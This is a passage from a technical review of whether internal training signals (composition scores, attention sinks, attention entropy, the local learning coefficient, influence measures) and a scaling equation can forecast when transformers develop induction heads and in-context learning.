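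It equals 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction, and *k* if they spread evenly over *k* directions. For the head that became the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, the ratio jumped well before the head attended to the right place. The last column shows the head's selectivity for that place:

| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
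| 0.54 billion | 27 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48 | 172 |

Xu describes this as a 12-fold lead in tokens, from 0.54 to 6.3 billion. The true lead is probably shorter, because one head already had a selectivity of 125 at 2.1 billion tokens. If that was the same head, the lead is at most about fourfold.

Across the three models, the participation ratio rose one or two checkpoints before induction selectivity did in all ten induction heads that Xu sampled. This is one of the more promising results, but Xu picked those heads from the final checkpoints. Ranking all heads by their participation ratio over training doesn't single out the induction heads, since sink heads and general-purpose heads in the first two layers rank higher. A high ratio shows that a head's output varies from prompt to prompt, which can happen for many reasons. All three models learned induction,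 so they can't be used to estimate how often the measure would give a false alarm.

### Composition scores

The composition score measures, directly from the weights, how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes:

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ determines what the earlier head writes, $W_{QK}$ is the later head's query-key matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes in directions that the later head's keys are sensitive to. With vectors of 256 numbers, two unrelated random matrices score about 1/√256, or 0.06, rather than zero.

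Hoogland and colleagues tracked this score in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The heads that later became induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near step 900. Previous-token attention began its main rise around step 6,500, and prefix matching followed from about step 8,500. The researchers conclude that the circuit's foundations form before "any measurable change in model outputs or attention patterns". This is slightly too strong, because they also report that between steps 900 and 6,500 some first-layer heads began attending more to the previous token and the model's predictions of common phrases improved.

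The early rise also wasn't specific to the circuit. At first, the future induction heads composed with other first-layer heads as well as with the future previous-token heads. The scores for the unneeded pairs fell only later. An observer at step 2,000 might have seen that the layers were starting to compose, without being able to tell which pair would form the circuit or when.

Li found no such lead in Pythia. The score between the final model's previous-token head and its induction heads stayed at its baseline for the first 0.5 billion tokens, then rose in the same window as induction. The score does seem to measure the right connection, because in the finished Pythia-410m, the main previous-token head had the highest score of all earlier heads with each of the three induction heads tested.

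Sparse checkpoints can't fully explain the disagreement. In the small model, composition began about nine times earlier in training than prefix matching. Pythia begins to copy between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens into training, so the same ratio would put its rise in composition at roughly 0.12 to 0.23 billion. Li's baseline readings extend past that point. The models also differ in depth, in how they encode position and in whether they have MLP layers, and any of these differences could contribute to the disagreement.

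Anyone building a practical alarm would also have to choose which pairs of heads to watch. They could track the highest score over all pairs, but Pythia-410m has about 70,000 pairs of heads in different layers, so some will score highly by chance or for reasons unrelated to induction. Nobody seems to have tested whether this maximum gives useful warning.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a head that puts much of its attention on the first token, whatever the text says. Sinks are easy to detect and very common: by the end of training, 58% to 81% of heads in the three models that Xu studied were sinks. In two of the models, they spread much later than induction developed:

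| Model | At least 3 induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens | 11.5 |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 419 billion tokens | 21 |

In OLMo 1B, the share of attention heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between adjacent checkpoints, long after in-context learning had started. Someone could easily mistake this jump for the start of in-context learning.

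These milestones compare when a few induction heads appear with when half of all heads are sinks, so they don't show when sinks first appeared. In Pythia 1B, sinks already made up 11% of heads at 6.3 billion tokens, the checkpoint where Xu first detects induction in the main comparison. OLMoE had both sinks and induction heads at its earliest public checkpoint. For OLMo 1B, Xu writes that the first sink appeared at 10 billion tokens, but the reported counts are zero up to 52 billion. The first sink might therefore appear around the same time as induction, but there is no evidence that it gives advance warning.

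### Attention entropy

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

$$H_k = -\sum_{j\le k} a_{kj}\ln a_{kj},$$

where $a_{kj}$ is the attention from position *k* to position *j*. It is highest when attention is uniform and zero when all of it goes to one position. Unlike the previous-token score, it doesn't require knowing which pattern a head will learn.

Baherwani and colleagues tracked the entropy of attention heads in a one-layer transformer that reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each determined by three of the input bits. The loss fell in sudden stages as the network learned which bits to use. In the stage they examined, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two heads dropped sharply at the same time as the loss, so it gave no early warning. Adding a bias toward the correct positions made the network learn the task smoothly and almost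 at once, which confirms that the delay came from finding those positions.

Attention entropy may fall even later in other tasks. In a transformer that learned regression from its prompt, Hoogland and colleagues found that in-context learning emerged during the first half of one period of training, while several heads developed concentrated attention near its end. No published study seems to have tested whether entropy falls before the onset of induction in a language model.

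Attention entropy's generality also makes it less sensitive than the previous-token score. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 63 positions, then raises the previous token's share from 1.6% to 10% and keeps the rest uniform. The previous-token score grows sixfold, but entropy falls by only 2.5%. Even at a share of 37%, the value in Pythia at step 512, entropy would be only about 21% lower. Attention sinks also reduce entropy, so a fall wouldn't show which pattern had formed.

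### Repetition and parallel representations

Gopalani and Hu saw attention move during loss plateaus. This movement gives early warning, but only to someone who already knows which positions are correct. Model outputs also become repetitive and internal vectors nearly parallel during the same plateaus, and someone without that knowledge can use these as warnings.

Their main task gives a small transformer 16 numbers and asks for the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. Within about 50 steps, around 80% of the network's output tokens were the same as the next output token, and the average cosine similarity between its vectors for different positions rose to about 0.95, where 1 means exactly parallel. Both measures began to fall between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was still barely moving, so the fall is a possible leading indicator. Attention seems to drive this pattern. When the researchers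 supplied fully trained attention weights and embeddings from the start, the loss plateau and the parallel vectors largely disappeared, whereas supplying a trained MLP had little effect.

The best form of the measure depends on the task. When the correct answers never repeated a token consecutively, the network's outputs showed no burst of consecutive repeats, though they still overused a few tokens.

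In real language models, the connection between parallel vectors and induction is unknown. In four Pythia models, average similarity between vectors rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. That fall might come before the 7B model begins to copy, but this is uncertain because Howe tested only a smaller OLMo-2 model, which began to copy somewhere between 1 and 21 billion tokens. A model could also lose its parallel vectors by learning which words commonly follow one another, without forming an induction circuit.

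## Does the learning coefficient move before in-context learning appears?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) dipped slightly before in-context learning (ICL) appeared in one small language model, but it provided no early signal in a model that learned regression from its prompt. No published study appears to have measured how well it forecasts ICL. It is still worth studying because, unlike most of the measures covered so far, it doesn't require knowing which heads or attention patterns to watch. The LLC describes how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights, meaning how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss.

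### Volume near a minimum

Take a network at a minimum of the loss, and consider every nearby setting of the weights whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. These settings fill a volume *V*(ε), which shrinks as ε does. The LLC, written λ, is the exponent that describes how fast:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where *c* is a constant. (Some landscapes add a logarithmic factor, which leaves λ unchanged.) Halving ε multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$.

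With two weights, the volume is an area. If the excess loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the allowed region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If the excess loss is just $w_1^2$, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2.

| Excess loss near the minimum | LLC | Area left after halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 1 | 50% |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ unused | 1/2 | 71% |
| $w_1^4+w_2^4$ | 1/2 | 71% |
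| $w_1^2\,w_2^4$ | 1/4 | 84% |

Each ordinary quadratic direction adds 1/2 to the LLC, so a network with *d* weights and no degeneracy has an LLC of *d*/2. The steepness of these directions doesn't change the LLC. If the excess loss is $100w_1^2+100w_2^2$, the disc has a hundredth of the area, but halving ε still halves that area.

### Why a new ability might change the LLC

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which, like the phase-transition theory of attention, is about Bayesian learning. With *n* training samples, the theory gives each region of weight space a free energy of approximately

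$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n,$$

where *L* is the lowest loss in the region. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats higher than another, but an LLC lower by 5. The simpler solution wins until *n* reaches about 4,200, and then the more accurate one takes over. The loss falls and the LLC rises.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the LLC to rank the solutions that fit a fixed dataset. As with the attention transition, this ranking does not predict when training switches from one solution to another, which depends on the optimizer's dynamics. In their small networks trained on modular addition, the solution that generalizes has a lower LLC than the one that memorizes, so a new ability can come with a fall in the LLC as well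 as a rise. They report that LLC curves track the onset of generalization, which would make the LLC a coincident indicator there.

### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead start a sampler at a checkpoint $w^*$ and let it wander nearby, visiting weights *w* with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

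The factor *nβ* sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and γ sets how tightly it stays near the checkpoint. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average sampled loss}-\text{loss at } w^*\big).$$

To see why this works, ignore γ for a moment. If *V*(ε) grows as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the amount of space at an excess loss of exactly ε is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The average excess loss is then

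$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}=\frac{\lambda}{n\beta},$$

and multiplying by *nβ* gives λ. In a more degenerate landscape, the sampler has more low-loss places to go, so the average stays lower.

Each sampling step moves the weights slightly down the gradient, pulls them back toward the checkpoint and adds random noise. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, with *nβ* = 21.7 and γ = 100. That is 4,000 gradient steps per checkpoint, compared with 50,000 for the whole training run. Computing the full curve took about 200 GPU hours. Previous-token scores take far less compute, since they only require running the model on some text.

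The pull toward the checkpoint also changes what the estimate means. For a direction with excess loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, the formula gives

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

instead of 1/2. With the settings above, a steep direction (*h* = 100) adds 0.48 and a shallow one (*h* = 1) adds only 0.09. The estimate therefore depends on steepness even though the true LLC does not. It isn't simply a measure of steepness, though. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimated LLC kept rising after step 20,000, while standard measures of curvature had begun to fall.

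### A small dip before in-context learning

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of their two-layer language model into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, then looked for what had changed in each stage:

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts common pairs of tokens |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Predicts common longer phrases and uses position |
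| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and ICL appear |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None identified |

The LLC peaked around step 6,500, about 2,000 steps before the stage in which ICL developed, which is the best evidence that the LLC can move first. The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, so the dip is probably not specific to one run.

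However, the dip gave no earlier warning than the first rise in previous-token attention, and it came well after the rise in composition scores. The reason for the dip is unclear. Hoogland and colleagues suggest it may be related to interaction between heads, and say the theory does not yet account for stages in which the LLC falls.

The larger movements in the LLC aren't specific to ICL. By step 6,500 the LLC had already risen by about 49, mostly while the model was learning which tokens commonly occur together. It rose less than a fifth as much during the ICL stage.

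### No lead in the regression model

The second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learns linear regression from its prompt. Its stages look quite different:

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Ignores the examples and predicts values near zero |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | ICL appears |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | ICL gets worse on unusually large inputs |
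| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many normalization weights shrink to zero |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None identified |

Here in-context learning appeared in the same stage as the largest rise in the LLC and the largest fall in the loss, and the LLC did not dip beforehand. The stage boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also clearly visible in the loss, so the LLC added little information.

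The learning coefficient was more informative later. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it fell by more than 56 while the loss improved by only 0.12. During that time, many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, and the model's output came to depend on only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Changing the weights that feed the unused dimensions then had little effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall.

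An alarm for ICL based on the LLC would be hard to write, because the LLC behaves differently in the two models. An alarm that went off when the LLC started falling would have given some warning in the language model, but in the regression model it would have gone off at step 40,000, after ICL had developed. An alarm based on the first plateau does no better. That plateau came just before ICL in the regression model, but in the language model it came before the learning of common phrases, more than 7,000 steps before ICL. A plateau shows that one period of change has ended, but not which ability comes next.

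### Could anyone have read the curve during training?

Hoogland and colleagues identified the plateaus after training had ended, by fitting a smooth curve to all the LLC estimates and placing boundaries where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The smoothed value at step 6,500 therefore depends partly on estimates from later checkpoints. Someone watching the run live would have needed to see the LLC fall for a while before knowing it had peaked, which would have used up some of the 2,000 steps.

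The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how close to zero the slope must be. In three of the five language-model runs, the procedure split the last stage into two extra stages. Once researchers fix these choices, a program can find the boundaries, but a forecast would need a version of the procedure that uses only past checkpoints.

Noise makes a small dip harder to detect. In the regression model, the estimate's standard deviation across random seeds averaged 4.2, so a fall of 44 is clear but a fall of 1.57 would be hard to distinguish from noise. The noise may be different in the language model, where the researchers reduced its effect on the curve by giving the sampler the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint.

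The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum, and a network mid-training is usually not at one. Earlier work found that the estimator gives sensible results throughout training, and Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates when they kept the sampler close enough to the checkpoint. They call the reason for this an open problem. Their estimates for the regression model barely depended on the batch size, or on the size of the sampling dataset once it was large enough. But settings that worked at the end of training could fail at earlier checkpoints.

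The two-weight model of a plateau, with loss $\tfrac12(1-uv)^2$, shows what can go wrong. At the end of training its LLC is 1/2, because the weights can slide along the curve *uv* = 1 at no cost. Applying the estimator with the language model's settings, and assuming that the sampler reaches its target distribution, gives roughly these values:

| Point in training | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Start of the plateau | −0.05 |
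| Loss at half its starting value | −1.3 |
| End of training | 0.15 |

The negative values arise because the sampler drifts down a slope to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, not because of degeneracy. In a real network, many other directions push the estimate up, so a steeper slope could cause a dip without making the estimate negative. This might have contributed to the dip in the language model, though nobody seems to have tested it.

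### The case for a measure that needs no circuit

Hoogland and colleagues emphasize that the LLC is an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures built from knowledge of a particular mechanism. This is an advantage because a previous-token score can forecast only abilities that depend on previous-token attention, and someone has to discover that dependence first. The LLC detected the late changes in the regression model without anyone specifying normalization weights in advance.

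For ICL, though, the advantage is small, since researchers already know the induction circuit and can measure its parts with little compute. The LLC is more promising for abilities whose mechanism is unknown, but even there it could only show that something had changed, and researchers would still have to work out what. A warning of an unidentified change is also hard to score as a forecast, because almost any later development could count as a success.

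### Learning coefficients for single heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) restricts the LLC to one attention head by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. This shows how much structure the head contains. The loss can also be measured on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, to show how much of that structure matters for that kind of text.

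They applied this to the same type of two-layer language model. Heads with similar roles had similar LLC curves over training, and a standard clustering method recovered the roles from the curves alone. But they say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing how the curves developed, so this method works best in retrospect.

The restricted LLC did show that the model's two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart. Measured on code, where repeated patterns are common, one head's LLC reached its turning point and its peak much later than the other's. To check this, Wang and colleagues removed each head's contribution in turn and measured how much ICL remained. The ICL that depended on each head finished developing around the time that head's LLC peaked. When they let the sampler vary both heads together, the LLC peaked when the model's overall in-context score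 stopped improving.

The restricted LLC gave no advance warning of ICL in this experiment. It peaked when the improvement was over, and the earlier turning point in its curve coincided with the development of ICL in the corresponding head. Restricting the LLC makes it easier to interpret but gives up its main advantage, because an observer would need to know which heads to follow.

Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their LLC estimates are accurate, because the true LLC of a transformer is unknown, but they expect the estimates to rank heads correctly.

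### Influence between repeated tokens

The same kind of sampler can measure how strongly learning one token affects another. As it wanders near a checkpoint, the losses on different tokens go up and down. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* treats two tokens as influencing each other when their losses move together, which it measures with the covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$$

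over the sampled weights. (The paper reverses the sign and, for language models, rescales the result to a correlation.) If one mechanism improves the prediction of every repeated token, then nearby weights that weaken it should raise the loss on all of them together.

The theory predicts that influence can peak in the middle of a transition. Suppose the sampler spends a share *p* of its time in a new solution, where the loss on each of two tokens is 2 nats lower. This adds 4*p*(1 − *p*) to the covariance between the two losses, which is 0.04 when *p* is 1% and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. By this argument, the signal should be weak early on, when a forecast would be most useful.

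Results from public checkpoints of Pythia-14M appear more encouraging. Influence among repeated tokens in ordinary text began to change at step 128, well before the larger Pythia models could copy. But many repeated pairs in ordinary text are also common phrases, so the early change could come from the model learning common token pairs, which it can predict without an induction circuit.

In a more controlled test, the researchers used repeated random sequences that shared no tokens with one another. They ran it on their Pythia-14M model, which they had saved every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply as induction heads formed, while influence involving the unrepeated halves did not. The induction score started to rise just before the influence according to the paper's text, or together with it according to a figure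 caption, so influence was not a leading indicator in this run.

Another experiment gives a different picture. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times from the same starting weights and on the same data in the same order. In each run except a control, they multiplied the loss on repeated-pattern tokens by four for 500 steps:

| Start of the extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
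|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed or prevented |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in when they formed |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 |

In the control run, induction heads formed around step 7,000. The influence measure changed gradually for the first 2,000 steps and then much faster, so it was moving quickly thousands of steps before the heads appeared. It also indicated when extra weight on repeated patterns would help. This is the most promising sign that any tool based on this approach changes before the heads form. However, this result comes from a single set of starting weights, with no threshold fixed in advance and no test on runs where induction can't develop. It also doesn't match the Pythia-14M run.

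The experiment provides stronger evidence about causes than about forecasting. A 500-step change in how much repeated patterns counted in training moved the formation of induction heads by about 2,000 steps in some runs. The experiment does not show that the influence measure or the LLC affects the timing.

### Tests from 2026

Howe says Hoogland and colleagues detected stages "retrospectively", and the forecasts Howe scored don't include the LLC. The closest thing to a direct test comes from another setting. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight algorithmic tasks at once, including copying, sorting and addition. Billa counted an ability as acquired when accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints, and checked which measures had a distinct transition before that point.

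In the smallest model, with 405,000 parameters, the LLC had no such transition. According to the paper's text, it peaked around step 400 and then declined continuously, although a figure caption describes it as rising along with accuracy on one task. Another measure, RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's internal vectors effectively use, had a transition before all eight hard cases. It collapsed early in training and then recovered.

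This comparison is less unfavorable to the LLC than it seems. RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task, while the hard tasks usually took thousands of steps to learn, so almost any change that early would come before the model learned them. The LLC's peak at step 400 was also that early, but Billa did not count it as a distinct event. RankMe also failed to predict the order in which the model learned the hard tasks, so it would be a poor guide to timing.

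The LLC was also at a disadvantage because it covered the whole model, while Billa computed the other measures separately for each task. The eight tasks developed at different times, so a single curve could easily blur their transitions. A fairer test would compute the LLC separately on each task's data, as Wang and colleagues did with code.

Billa also applied RankMe to three Pythia models, using prompts that included a small test of ICL with invented labels. RankMe gave no advance warning of ICL on this test. Billa attributes this to the task being easy for the larger models, which learn it too quickly for any gap to appear.

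## How much of the timing follows from batch size and context length?

In the main study of this question, batch size (the number of sequences the network processes at each training step) and context length (the number of tokens in each sequence) explain most of the differences in onset among models. Developers choose both before training, so a forecast based on them needs no measurements of the network, and an internal signal is only worth using if it forecasts better. But the forecast is rough, predicting onset too early for Pythia and missing by a wide margin for some larger settings.

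### The equation

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. In the main series, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 with a context of 1,024 tokens, and the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch size of 16. They dated onset to the point where the highest prefix-matching score of any head began to rise. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. They excluded those runs and added six Pythia models, for a total of 35 models.

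They then fitted a linear regression to the logarithms:

$$\ln U = 13.26 - 0.37\ln B - 0.62\ln C,$$

where *U* is the number of updates before onset, *B* is the batch size and *C* is the context length. This is the same as

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000.$$

Each update processes *BC* tokens, so the number of tokens before onset is $T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$. Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the updates needed by 23% but raises the tokens needed by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

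Model size made no significant difference. Its exponent was −0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to 0.125). A moderate effect remains possible, because the interval is consistent with a 6.9-billion-parameter model needing anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates as a 50-million-parameter model.

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. This makes the equation look slightly better than it is, because both counts include the factor *BC*, which varies about 4,000-fold across the models. In cross-validation, a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the other seven. It explained 77% to 93% of the variance in log updates, depending on the split. Even these splits did not fully test the equation on new settings, since all six Pythia models share one batch size and context length.

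They also trained six configurations with three random seeds each. The predictions below use the unrounded coefficients:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Measured updates (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 |

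Some predictions are almost exact, but in one configuration onset took about 50% longer than predicted. At large context lengths and batch sizes, further increases also speed up onset less than the equation implies. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context cut the measured number of updates before onset by 11%, compared with the 35% the equation implies. Going from a batch size of 128 to 512 cut it by 16% instead of 40%.

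Aoyama and colleagues noticed the flattening for batch sizes above 128. They suggest that adding more text to an update eventually stops improving the gradient. The exact amount of flattening is uncertain because their checkpoints were widely spaced. With a batch size of 128 and a context length of 1,024, onset fell between two checkpoints 763 updates apart.

### The date for Pythia

Pythia has a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the equation gives

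$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{1024^{0.37}\times 2048^{0.62}} \approx \frac{574{,}000}{13.0\times 113} \approx 391.$$

At about 2.1 million tokens per update, that is 0.82 billion tokens. The unrounded coefficients give 409 updates, or 0.86 billion tokens.

In the Pythia models that Howe tested, the onset came later than the predicted 409 updates. Prefix matching rose somewhere between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, or about 1.25 to 2.4 times the prediction.

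Defining onset differently doesn't remove the error. Aoyama and colleagues fitted separate equations for three other measures, which for Pythia put onset at 324 updates (average rank of the right token), 425 (how strongly a head raises the right token's score) and 451 (recall accuracy), all before step 512.

The equation mispredicts Pythia's onset even though six Pythia models were included in the fit. A likely reason is that the effect of batch size and context length flattens at high values, since Pythia has the largest batch size in the fit and is tied for the longest context. The closest configuration in the table, with a batch size of 512 and a context of 1,024, reached onset at about 810 updates. If further increases make onset only slightly earlier, Pythia's onset should come slightly before 810 updates, which would fit the checkpoints.

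The way a model encodes position may also affect the timing. In Li's small two-layer models, the circuit took 600 steps to form with learned position vectors, which GPT-2 uses, and about 940 with rotary position embeddings, which Pythia uses.

The equation accounts for all five of Howe's Pythia models starting to copy in the same interval, though their closely related training text could also explain this.

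Olsson and colleagues trained models well outside the equation's fitted range, with a context of 8,192 tokens and about 128 sequences per update. For these settings, the equation predicts onset at 375 updates, or 0.39 billion tokens. The models changed between about 1 and 5 billion tokens, roughly 2.5 to 13 times later. Some of this gap may come from the different measure of onset and other differences in training, but the equation would still need recalibrating before anyone could rely on it for contexts this long.

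### What decides whether the circuit forms at all

Batch size and context length mainly affect when induction heads form. Whether they form, and how strong they become, depends on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training text.

To separate the two effects, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the batch size and context length and varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose faster and higher. When only 30% of passages had a repeated pair, induction heads did not form. Repetition had no significant effect on when onset occurred (correlation −0.64, *p* = 0.12), but it may well bring onset forward by an amount too small to establish with seven models.

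A lack of repetition probably also explains why models with very short contexts failed to learn induction. More than 95% of the 16-token passages contained no repeated pair. Short context alone doesn't prevent this learning. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of four tokens.

Repetition has two parts, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is followed by B again and the second E by F again, but the second B is followed by a different token and the second F ends the sequence. The reliability is 2 out of 4, or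 0.5.

Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. Induction heads formed above a boundary of roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

The reliability has to be about 0.37 if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 0.89 if only 1% are. The strength of the induction heads was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency.

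This boundary doesn't carry over directly to ordinary text. In 64-token passages of the web text, the average frequency was 0.17 and the average reliability 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on such passages still formed induction heads. This may be because the artificial text applied the same repetition rates to every token. In real text, a name or technical term may repeat very reliably while most other words do not, a difference that doesn't show in the average.

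Other properties of the text matter near the boundary. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, training on only one of nine artificial languages produced induction heads. That language had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, neighboring tokens that depended on each other, and groups of tokens that behaved alike.

The sudden onset doesn't seem to require a sudden change in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly through training. Induction heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window where the score jumped. The paper concludes that the transition happens once training reaches a critical number of tokens. If so, that number must depend on the training settings, because onset ranged from about 21 million to 430 million tokens in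 the six configurations above.

### Why theory predicts the opposite effect of context

In the solvable model of Muşat and colleagues, the time to onset grows as *N*², where *N* is the number of item-label pairs in the prompt. Doubling the prompt therefore makes onset take about four times as long, whereas in the language models it cut the number of updates before onset by about a third.

The theoretical result isn't just a product of the model's simplifications. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained standard transformers on a similar task, in which the prompt lists pairs of tokens and then asks for the partner of one of them. They defined onset as 5% accuracy and found

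$$\text{time to onset} \approx 0.55\;N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\;N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of pairs made onset take almost five times as long. They suggest that the exponent is so high because two layers must each learn to pick out one position among many.

The conflict comes from what a longer context adds. In both recall tasks, each prompt has one question and one correct answer regardless of its length, so more pairs only add distractors, which weaken the signal from the right position. In language modeling, the network predicts every token, so doubling the context length doubles the number of predictions per update.

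Longer passages also contain more repetition. Given the average frequency and reliability in the web text, a 64-token passage should contain roughly 0.8 completed repeated pairs, and a 1,024-token passage about 65. The longer passage has about 80 times as many places where induction helps prediction, although it is only 16 times as long.

Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition can speed up onset in their task too. When the queried token appeared several times in the prompt, onset came up to four times sooner. With too much repetition, though, the network could learn shortcuts that failed on prompts without repeats.

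The equation fits this explanation. If only tokens per update mattered, batch size and context length would have the same exponent, but the exponent for context length is clearly larger. Doubling the context length while halving the batch size leaves tokens per update unchanged, yet the equation predicts about 16% fewer updates. Extra repetition could account for this reduction.

The model of Muşat and colleagues can't show the benefit of more text per update because it uses the average gradient over all possible prompts. A real update estimates that gradient from a limited sample, and more text makes the estimate less noisy.

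Distractors should still make induction harder to learn in language models. Aoyama and colleagues think the benefits of more text and more repetition outweigh this effect at first and then level off, after which distractors could start to delay onset. They saw signs of such a reversal in runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, but they don't know whether it is systematic or whether distractors caused it. Such a reversal could help explain the large error for Olsson and colleagues' models.

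### What the equation leaves out

The constant *T* includes the effects of every setting that the equation omits. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate in all the models they trained, so we can't tell from their data how learning rate affects onset. Learning rate did change the timing in Howe's small transformers.

Starting weights also affect the timing. In experiments by Fittschen and colleagues, a model whose body came from earlier training on English formed induction heads sooner than a model with random weights, which formed them between about 15 and 30 million words into training. An equation based only on batch size and context length predicts the same timing for both models.

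The equation also predicts an onset time for runs that will never develop induction heads, because its only inputs are batch size *B* and context length *C*. For example, a one-layer transformer can't form the circuit, and text without repeated pairs provides no training signal for it. Because the equation doesn't distinguish these runs from successful ones, it can't produce a useful false-alarm rate.

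For runs that succeed, predicting a single onset step per configuration can be hard to improve on. In Howe's 30 runs with identical settings, onset ranged from 5,650 to 7,400 steps, so a guess of 6,525 for every run would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. However, that guess requires earlier runs with the same settings, and it can't distinguish early runs from late ones. A fixed prediction also doesn't account for events during training. If a fault sets a Pythia run back at update 300, the equation still predicts onset at update 391.

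## Can the onset of a single training run be forecast?

The onset of a single run can be forecast in small transformers trained on a synthetic language. An alarm based on previous-token attention typically went off after about 84% of the time to onset had passed, and the remaining time was similar enough from run to run to give a useful forecast. This result comes from a single study by Howe, which nobody appears to have independently repeated. Forecasts for real language models rely on public checkpoints, which are too far apart to test the forecasts properly.

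### Thirty runs with the same settings

The equation based on batch size and context length can't predict which of two runs with the same settings will develop in-context learning earlier. To test whether previous-token attention can, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed.

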